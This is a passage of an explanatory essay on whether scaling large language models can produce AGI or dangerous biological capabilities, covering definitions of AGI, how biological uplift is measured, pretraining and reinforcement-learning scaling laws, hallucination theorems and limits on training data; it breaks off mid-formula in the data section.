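# Whether scaling current large language models can yield AGI or dangerous biological capabilities

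## What the question asks and the terms it turns on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, work through problems and use software tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Much of their improvement has come from scaling, which means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power. One of the most contested questions in the field is whether more scaling can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A separate dispute is over whether these models already give people meaningful help towards developing biological weapons, or soon will.

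Whether scaling can yield AGI and whether it can yield dangerous biological capabilities are separate questions that can have different answers. A model might explain a laboratory procedure very well, and find the mistake in one that failed, but lose track of any project that lasts a week. It would not be AGI, but it could still be dangerous, because the person using it can keep track of the project. Another system might do the desk work of every profession and add little to the biological danger, if would-be attackers still lack materials, equipment and hands-on skill, or if the developer blocks their requests well enough.

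The two questions also differ in timing. Most accounts place AGI in the future, so a slowdown in scaling would count against its arriving soon. The biological question may concern models already in use, and if one of those gives real help, halting progress would not remove it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers can also pass on abilities cheaply through distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes both points. It is a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies.

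Governments care how fast AI advances because its capabilities change faster than anyone can gather evidence about their effects. If governments make rules early, the rules may not work as intended, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Speed also matters to rival states, because a state that expects a decisive technology within a few years has little time to agree limits on it with a competitor.

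### How developers make and run a model

Developers start by collecting text from the internet and other sources. They remove duplicates and some harmful material, then split the rest into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

The next and broadest stage is pretraining. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty based on the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that did follow. The standard penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. An algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network, also called weights) in whatever direction would have made the penalty smaller. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. The average penalty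 is the "error" predicted by scaling laws, the fitted formulas behind much of the optimism about scaling. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

In post-training, developers improve the base model by training it on worked examples of the behaviour they want. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards attempts that score well. At first the scores came mostly from people marking the answers they preferred, but increasingly they come from automatic checks. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, compares this to a gym where the model tries coding problems or mathematical proofs that have clearly correct answers,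 a program checks each attempt, and the model shifts towards what passed. The article also says that the developer freezes the weights once training ends, so telling the model something new in conversation does not alter the network.

Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computing power. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and longer reasoning uses more of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without reasoning using a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and justifies that answer. The reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line, then chooses the coffee bean.

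Finally, developers wrap the model in software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory it can write to, or control of a computer. An agent is a model that plans, acts through such tools, looks at the result and acts again. The software often includes filters that block dangerous requests, although developers also train models to refuse them. A commercial product may therefore provide much less than the bare model could.

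### Two claims about scaling

Scaling can mean spending more on any of several things, so the meaning of "scaling will get us to AGI" depends on which of them the speaker has in mind.

The narrow claim is that scaling pretraining alone, with a larger network, more text and more computing power, eventually produces general intelligence. The broad claim is that current methods are enough if developers scale all of them, including reinforcement learning, inference and tools. The broad claim is much easier to believe and closer to what companies now do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

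People in this debate often switch between the two claims. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that we will not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". A defender of the broad claim could agree with much of that sentence, depending on how strictly "just" is read. But LeCun means something stronger, since he is building systems on a different architecture. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field has returned to an age of research. That view counts against relying on scale alone, but leaves open how much the new research must depart from current methods. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Transformer presents Sutskever as a sceptic and Hassabis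 as a scaler who is hedging, but it is not obvious from these remarks alone how much they disagree.

The distinction changes what counts as evidence. A huge pretraining run with disappointing results would weaken the narrow claim but hardly affect the broad one. A large improvement in mathematical ability after more RL would support only the broad claim.

The broad claim needs a limit on what counts as "the present family of methods". If every new technique joins that family once it works, the family will suffice for anything anyone ever builds, and the claim can never be proved false. Scaling ought to mean spending more on the same methods. Learning on the job is a useful test case. A model that keeps notes in a file and rereads them is using today's tools. If a model instead rewrote its own weights after every working day and got steadily better at the job, that would be a change of method,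 and its success would not show that scaling had been enough.

Few careful forecasts isolate scaling in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies. They range from a stall to systems that match people at cognitive work. In the two faster scenarios, developers both scale existing approaches and find new algorithms, so if either came true, it would do little to settle the argument about scaling alone.

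### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI has also changed over time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces one definition to a 1997 discussion of international security, which described systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper replaced the single threshold with five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Three other definitions are worth comparing because people quote predictions and promises based on them as if they concerned the same event.

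The first definition appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI specialists and of forecasters with strong track records. The second comes from Metaculus, a site that pools public predictions and must specify in advance what would settle each question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors the Metaculus question, lists all the criteria. The third and oldest definition is from OpenAI's 2018 charter.

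| | Forecasting Research Institute | Metaculus question, as mirrored on Manifold | OpenAI charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system must do | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test; assemble a model car; average 90% on exam questions across many subjects; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer | Be "highly autonomous" and outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" |
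| Physical skill | None | Yes, for the car | Unspecified |
| Cost limit | Five times equivalent human labour | None | None |
| How anyone would know | More than half of the survey panel agrees | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a vote of three judges | No test given |

In an adversarial Turing test, the judges try hard to tell the machine from a person and may send it images and audio as well as text. Metaculus also requires a single integrated system, so a chatbot combined with a separate car-building robot would not qualify.

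Definitions of AGI can disagree about the same system. A hypothetical system that runs entirely on a computer might beat nine in ten professionals on nearly every task in accountancy, law, programming and every other desk occupation. It converses well enough to fool determined judges, but it costs twice as much as the people it could replace and cannot learn to move a robot arm. If it is also on sale, as the Forecasting Research Institute requires, it is AGI by the Institute's definition. It is not AGI by the Metaculus criteria, because it cannot assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari. Under OpenAI's wording, the answer depends on how much of the world's valuable work is physical work such as nursing, building and cooking, and on who estimates that share.

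If the same system cost eight times as much as human labour, it would no longer meet the Institute's definition, even though its abilities had not changed. If it instead had a dexterous robot arm but failed at any project longer than a day, it could still pass the tests of conversation, car assembly, exams and short programming problems. Metaculus would then have to declare that AGI had arrived, although an employer would notice within days that the system could not complete longer projects.

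None of the three is simply the strictest, and small changes of wording matter even within one source. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the Metaculus page from March 2026, gives only the 90% average for the exam questions, while the version on Manifold adds a minimum of 75% in each subject. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute paraphrases its own definition as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile. Metaculus has also run an easier question under a very similar title, so a date for "AGI on Metaculus" means little unless one knows which question it answers. The easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a less demanding Turing test, a set of puzzles about ambiguous sentences, a good score on a school mathematics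 exam, and the exploration of all 24 rooms of an old Atari game.

OpenAI now seems less keen on the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has published new principles that give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

The definition of AGI also changes what scaling would have to achieve. If AGI must be able to build the car, then "scaled language models will reach AGI" is partly a claim about robots. If AGI covers only desk work, a system could qualify without being able to do even an afternoon of laboratory work, and such work matters a great deal for biology.

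### What biological uplift means

Biological uplift is the increase in what a person can do in biology with an AI model, compared with what the same person could do with other resources. The comparison is the whole point. A model that recites a textbook flawlessly gives no uplift to somebody who has the textbook open. Researchers therefore measure uplift with a control group: some participants get the model and the internet, others get the internet alone, and everyone attempts the same task. In the simplest case,

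uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

If 30 in 100 participants succeed with the model and 20 in 100 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. If the figures were 11 and 1, the uplift would still be ten points, but the factor would be eleven. Anyone quoting an uplift figure should say whether it is a difference or a ratio, and what the control group had to work with, because a comparison with the internet alone measures something different from a comparison with last year's model.

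Tests of dangerous biological capabilities nearly always use a substitute task. Weapons treaties, national security law and the danger of publishing a recipe keep researchers from testing the dangerous work itself, so they choose harmless procedures that require similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. How well performance on these procedures predicts the ability to do the dangerous work is a matter of judgement.

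The ability in question can be split into knowledge, planning and hands-on skill. Knowledge is knowing what the literature contains and what it means. Planning is choosing a workable route, ordering the steps and deciding what to do when one fails. Hands-on skill is carrying out the steps, and much of it is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and struggle to write it down. LLMs most plainly supply knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they let novices find and put together relevant information faster than searching does. They can also help with planning. Their help with hands-on skill is less clear, because a model can describe what a failing culture looks like or advise over live video, but the person must still carry out the steps.

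Help with one part of a project may do little to raise the chance of success if another part is the bottleneck. In an invented example, a beginner on a harmless laboratory project has a 90% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 50% chance of planning well and a 10% chance of managing the bench work, and the three are independent. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5%. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 5%, while coaching that lifted bench work from 10% to 30% would triple it to 13.5%. In real projects people retry and the parts depend on one another, but bottlenecks like this are why a model's high score on a written biology test does not translate directly into uplift.

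Who receives the help also matters. Novice uplift is help for people without laboratory training, and the worry is that many more people might become able to attempt what only specialists could attempt before. Expert uplift is help for people who already have that training. They are far fewer but start much closer to success, and a model may save them months or let them try something harder. A model may also run specialised biological design software for experts, or for novices who could not have operated it unaided. Specialists still disagree about which group gains more. A trial that recruits students cannot establish how much trained virologists gain, since their gains may be time saved on work they could have finished anyway.

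## What scaling laws predict about more data and computing power

Researchers fit scaling laws to the results of many smaller training runs to predict the loss, or average penalty on its predictions, of a larger model. These forecasts are valuable because a developer can normally afford to train its largest model only once, while the smaller runs are cheap. Scaling laws are also the most precise evidence on the narrow claim about pretraining. They are weaker evidence about AGI because nobody knows what loss would correspond to AGI.

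### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the first of these laws to shape the industry. The researchers, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers, the network design that nearly all LLMs use, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the size of the network from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the size of the dataset from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They also varied the network's depth and width, the length of the passages and the number of passages in each training step.

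The loss depended strongly on the network's size, the amount of data and the computing power, and very little on the network's shape. It followed a power law in each of the first three, so multiplying one of them by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Ten times the computing power, spent in the best way, multiplied it by about 0.89. The trends ran for more than six orders of magnitude without a visible bend, though Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that they must flatten eventually, since the loss cannot reach zero.

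"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The industry largely followed this advice. By early 2022, the largest models had 175 to 530 billion parameters, but most were still trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was a mistake and that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance in three ways. They varied the training length for models of fixed size, found the best model size for each of nine computing budgets, and fitted one formula to all the runs. All three methods supported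 roughly equal growth.

The disagreement came partly from a technical setting. During a run, the training program gradually makes smaller adjustments to the parameters, and the schedule for reducing them affects the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it would have with a schedule matched to the amount of data. Many of their models were also tiny, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bent slightly as models grew.

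Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same computing power as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on 1.4 trillion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Correctly predicting the result of a new experiment is much better evidence than fitting old data well, although they acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale.

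### Ten times the computing power

The formula that they fitted is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. After the words "she was born in", many towns could follow, and no amount of training would reveal which one comes next in a page the model has never seen. E is therefore a floor set by the unpredictability of text. The second term is the extra loss from having a network of limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from limited training, and it shrinks as D grows. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

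Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb for estimating the computing power needed for training. To process one token, a network with N parameters performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N FLOP. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. For Chinchilla, that is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

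With the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28), the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla (1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163). If the developer had ten times the computing power and split the increase equally between parameters and data, N and D would each grow by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The last two terms would fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss would be 1.865.

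A fall of 0.07 raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) only from 14.4% to 15.5%, but it removes 29% of the loss above the floor, which is all that training could ever remove. Removing half of that loss would take about a hundred times Chinchilla's computing power. The formula therefore predicts steady gains for as long as developers keep multiplying computing power. The next section discusses whether they can.

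The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got noticeably different constants. This was partly because the published constants had been rounded, and partly because the original fitting program averaged errors where it should have added them, which made it stop searching too early. The programming mistake also explains why the original margins of error were too small. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

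| | Hoffmann and colleagues: Chinchilla | Ten times the computing power | Besiroglu and colleagues: Chinchilla | Ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.865 | 1.974 | 1.921 |

(Rounding puts some columns out by 0.001.)

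The re-fit raises the floor, so by these constants Chinchilla's loss was only 0.157 above it, instead of 0.247, and the model had less left to gain. The re-fit also resolves a contradiction between the original formula, which implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla itself, which Hoffmann and colleagues had trained on 20. By their own constants, a model half its size could have reached the same loss with about 16% less computing power. With the new constants, the best ratio is about 20, in line with the other two methods, and the half-sized model needs 2.6 times the tokens and 30% more computing power to match Chinchilla. A company might still choose the smaller model, since it costs half as much to run for every token it produces.

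Besiroglu and colleagues did not overturn the main finding, that model size and data should grow together. But their work shows that estimates of the floor, E, can be unreliable. Researchers infer E from where a fitted curve seems to be heading rather than measuring it directly, and a bug in the fitting program moved the estimate by more than the whole predicted gain from ten times the computing power.

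Even the form of the equation can still be improved. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. On one large set of training runs, it had less than half the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to bigger datasets, but it was hardly better on the most distant predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls a scaling law a local empirical model because the slope can differ across ranges of size and data. That seems to be the right way to read all of these curves, which are reliable near the runs they were fitted to and less so with each tenfold increase beyond them.

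### From loss to abilities

Even an exactly correct forecast of loss is not enough to predict what a model will be able to do, because loss is an average and can hide large changes in particular abilities. Imagine that one token in every hundred states the result of a long calculation, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer there rises from 1% to 90%. The model has become fairly reliable at calculation, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.045, which is less than the original formula predicts from ten times the computing power. Slightly better guesses at ordinary words could produce the same fall with no new ability.

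The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher shows how unevenly a small improvement can spread. By the original constants their predicted losses differ by less than 0.06, and by the re-fitted ones by less than 0.03. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla gained more than ten points on a reading comprehension test and 1.6 points on a test of common sense, and lost ground in college mathematics and formal logic. Its tendency to produce toxic text hardly changed. (They had also altered the training algorithm and the way the program split text into tokens, so the loss may not account for every difference.)

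Some researchers argue that large models acquire emergent abilities. On a number of tests, models score close to zero until they reach a certain size, beyond which scores rise sharply. If abilities appear this way, a developer could train a model with a dangerous skill that no smaller model had shown any sign of.

Critics reply that the jump often comes from how the task is scored. If a ten-step task earns a mark only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes it about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though the underlying skill rises smoothly. Giving marks for each correct step would have made the jump predictable.

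The number of attempts matters in the same way. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a model on BoxNet, a puzzle task. Before any reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts, but it solved 34% of the problems when given 1,024 tries at each. A test that allowed one try per problem would have suggested that the model couldn't do the task, when it already could at a low rate.

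I don't think this reply removes the worry, because people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program either runs or it doesn't, and a laboratory procedure fails if one of its ten steps is ruined. A model can therefore become useful quite suddenly even though its underlying skill grew gradually. The critics have shown that evaluators can often get some warning of such a jump if they score the parts of a task and allow the model many attempts.

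Forecasting a score from a scaling law therefore requires a second curve. Researchers first predict the loss from the size of the training run, then use existing models to estimate how scores on a particular test rise as loss falls. This second curve is usually S-shaped because no score can exceed 100%. Some evidence suggests that loss tracks general quality. Kaplan and colleagues found that as a model improved on the kind of text it was trained on, it improved on books and Wikipedia at nearly the same rate. But researchers can fit the second curve only if existing models already score above chance. They cannot fit it for an ability that no existing model measurably shows, and anyone trying to predict the arrival of AGI from a loss curve faces this problem.

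### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

The scaling laws discussed so far concern pretraining, and reinforcement learning (RL) and inference need not follow them. An RL score such as the share of maths problems a model solves cannot exceed 100%.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study of the question. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the chips that developers train on), mostly on maths problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested progress on 1,000 problems held back from training, and found that it followed an S-curve:

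share of the eventual gain = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^s)

Here C is the computing power spent on RL, M is the amount at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, a run that uses M has half the gain, a run that uses ten times as much has 91%, and a run that uses a hundred times as much has 99%. Progress along the same curve can therefore look fast or nearly stalled, depending on how much computing power has already been used.

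Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, predicted the next 50,000, and came close to the actual result. This supports the curve, but only over a single doubling of compute, whereas the early pretraining work covered six orders of magnitude. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Even a small change, using a more precise number format in the network's final layer, raised the ceiling from 52% of attempts to 61%. Some recipes that were ahead with small amounts of compute fell behind with large amounts. If one company's RL results plateau, the cause may therefore be that company's method rather than a limit of RL in general.

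Pretraining affects the curve too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that discusses these experiments, notes that a larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL computing power. Enlarging the base model may therefore make all later RL more effective, so it is hard to attribute a gain to one kind of scaling or the other.

It is also unclear how much RL creates new abilities and how much it makes existing ones more reliable. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems. The trained models usually did better than the original models when given one attempt but worse when given 1,024, especially in mathematics. They had become more consistent but less varied. Across solutions to 240 questions, the 14-billion-parameter model used 2.66 different strategies per question after training,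 down from 3.24.

There were exceptions. On BoxNet, the same model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. About one in eight of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers by the original model to the same question, though 16 is too few to show that the original model could never have found it. Cheng and colleagues also fitted scaling curves to their runs, which predicted later performance well for some kinds of task and less well for others. Gains from RL on one subject do not reliably carry over to others, which matters if the goal is general intelligence.

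### What reinforcement learning buys

The best-known case for pessimism about these newer kinds of scaling is *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Increasing inference compute about 100-fold raised the model's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, and because both charts use a logarithmic scale, RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute therefore takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

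Ord checks this against later models. As RL training increased 10,000-fold across o1 and its successor o3, scores rose from about 26% to 88%, which fits. According to Ord, o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, and GPT-5 had about ten times as much as o3. He finds that each step improved performance about as much as letting the older model write three times as many tokens.

Ord notes that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He adopts earlier estimates that an equivalent gain from inference takes about 1,000 times more compute. For RL, he doubles the number of factors of ten from three to six, which gives 1,000,000 times more compute, though he admits that this figure is an educated guess.

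Ord argues that scaling RL has seemed cheap because developers started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total training cost by only about a tenth. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost as fast as RL does. Based on its launch chart for Grok 4, xAI appears to have been using as much computing power for RL as for pretraining by July 2025. If Ord is right, developers will soon be unable to scale RL cheaply and will have to rely on inference, which they pay for every time somebody uses the model.

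The main published reply is *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It accepts that RL gains come largely with longer and more expensive reasoning, but disputes that the cost persists. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, but warns that distilled models tend to do better on tests than in practice.

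Falling prices are a good guide to who will be able to afford a given ability, but a weaker guide to how fast the frontier moves. In Ord's example, moving from an ordinary model to a reasoning model took about 30 times more tokens. At Epoch AI's rates of price decline, the cost would fall back to its original level in one and a half to two years. By then, though, the developer wants the next ability and has to pay the high price again. Falling prices therefore spread abilities quickly, which may be the more important fact for biological risk, but the first demonstration of an ability remains expensive.

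Epoch AI's second objection is to the 10,000-fold figure itself. Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed most of the numbers. The charts also concern early models, when RL used so little compute that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI notes that performance rises more than twice as steeply with compute under the recipe of Khatri and colleagues as under an older standard method, though their runs were much smaller than those of o1 and o3. Epoch AI also says that RL lets models perform some tasks that no amount of inference would have achieved before, so a fixed exchange rate between RL and inference cannot apply to those tasks.

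*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that algorithms and chips keep improving regardless, together increasing effective computing power by an estimated factor of ten every 1.6 years. If that rate is right and applies fully to RL, the million-fold increase in Ord's estimate would take almost ten years with flat budgets. Much of that increase would come from new algorithms, so it would be poor evidence that scaling the same methods was enough.

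Ord's own forecast is milder than his headline numbers might suggest. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he told readers that RL probably had one cheap factor of ten left and perhaps another after it, and that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also argued that RL works best where a program can check the answer and where companies care enough to train, so test scores in mathematics and coding may now overstate progress on everything else. I think that the direction of Ord's argument is sound, since nobody can repeat a million-fold increase that began near zero, but that the figure of 10,000 deserves very little weight.

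### What theorems about unavoidable error imply

Mathematicians have proved theorems about language models making things up, but the theorems prove less than some people claim when they argue that scaling cannot produce AGI because models must make things up.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that no one could work out from patterns in the data. They assumed that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be true. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, many other birthdays probably do not appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for the missing birthdays. It cannot tell the true ones from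 the false ones, so when it writes freely it will invent birthdays at a rate close to the share that appeared once.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended this to errors more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They showed that a pretrained model that cannot reliably tell valid statements from invalid ones must also produce invalid ones, at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges statements. They also argued that models keep making these errors after pretraining because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which leads developers to train models to guess.

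Pretraining on more text lowers the loss, but by itself it will not stop a model from inventing facts that its data barely covers, which counts somewhat against the narrow claim. This limit is separate from the floor E in the scaling law, which measures how unpredictable text is. A model whose loss equaled E could still write a false birthday, because a perfect predictor of text would produce birthdays that are merely plausible.

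The theorems imply much less about AGI. They apply to a model that must answer from what it learned in training, but a developer can give the same model a search engine or train it to decline to answer. They also do not set a minimum error rate for arithmetic, programming or other rule-based tasks. People do not know strangers' birthdays either, and none of the definitions of AGI in the previous section requires a system that never errs.

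The more serious concern is about long tasks. A system that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of steps will complete a hundred steps without one only 37% of the time. However, no theorem shows that the error rate must stay at 1%, or that the system can't check its work and go back to correct it. Researchers have to test models to find out whether they can learn to notice their own mistakes.

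## Whether data, computing power and money can keep growing

Developers can achieve the lower loss that scaling laws predict only if they can obtain and pay for enough data and computing power. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* projected that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. Such a run would need more text, chips, electricity and money than any developer is known to have assembled.

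### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are around 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text good enough for training, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion.

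Villalobos and colleagues then assumed that only 10% to 40% of web text was worth keeping, because models do better when developers discard most of it. They also multiplied the remainder by up to five, because a model can benefit from reading the same text several times. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore already includes rereading, and multiplying it again for repetition would count the same benefit twice. The number of distinct useful tokens is probably nearer 100 trillion.

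Training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and the largest held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected that if this growth continued, developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. The stock would last only until 2027 if developers modestly "overtrained" their models, which means training a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run.

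An earlier version of the same analysis predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens, on the assumption that good training data had to be roughly half books, papers and similar material. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages worked at least as well, and that repeating data did little harm. The forecast moved four years later because the definition of usable text changed, so the current date could also change.

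No newer estimate has replaced this one. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* notes that the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, still repeats the range of 2026 to 2032. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives figures for a rough check. It puts Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most training sets, at more than 100 trillion tokens and typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion. A dataset of 20 trillion tokens in January 2026 that grew 2.4-fold a year would reach 300 trillion around the start of 2029.

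The largest reported training datasets are still well below the estimated stock of data, though companies no longer disclose what their best models are trained on. These figures do not fit the boldest claims about a shortage. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI training has already exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever as saying that the world has reached "peak data".

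### A training run that needs more text than there is

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, and with training taking about 6ND FLOP, a run of C FLOP needs

D = √(20C/6)

tokens. For 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, that is about 816 trillion tokens and a model with 41 trillion parameters. The run would need 2.7 times the estimated stock. With 300 trillion tokens, the largest run that keeps to the rule is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about a seventh of the size. But the interval around the estimate is wide enough to change the answer, because a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would be sufficient.

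Each way round the shortage drops a different assumption from this calculation.

| Way round | Assumption it drops |
|---|---|
| Train a bigger model on the same text | A model needs 20 tokens per parameter |
| Repeat the text more often | A model can profit from only a few readings |
| Add images, video or private messages | Only public text counts |
| Have models write new text | People must write the training text |
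| Spend more on reinforcement learning | Computing power goes mostly on predicting text |
| Find methods that learn more from each token | A given loss always takes the same amount of text |

The simplest of these is to train a bigger model. With 300 trillion tokens and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a developer could train a model of 111 trillion parameters. Its improvement in loss over the largest run that keeps to the 20-token rule would be about half of what unlimited text would allow, using the original Chinchilla constants, or about nine-tenths using the re-fitted ones. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this approach can yield gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more computing power before it plateaus. All of these figures come from extending the formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to.

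The evidence on repetition comes from direct experiments. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the results as

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

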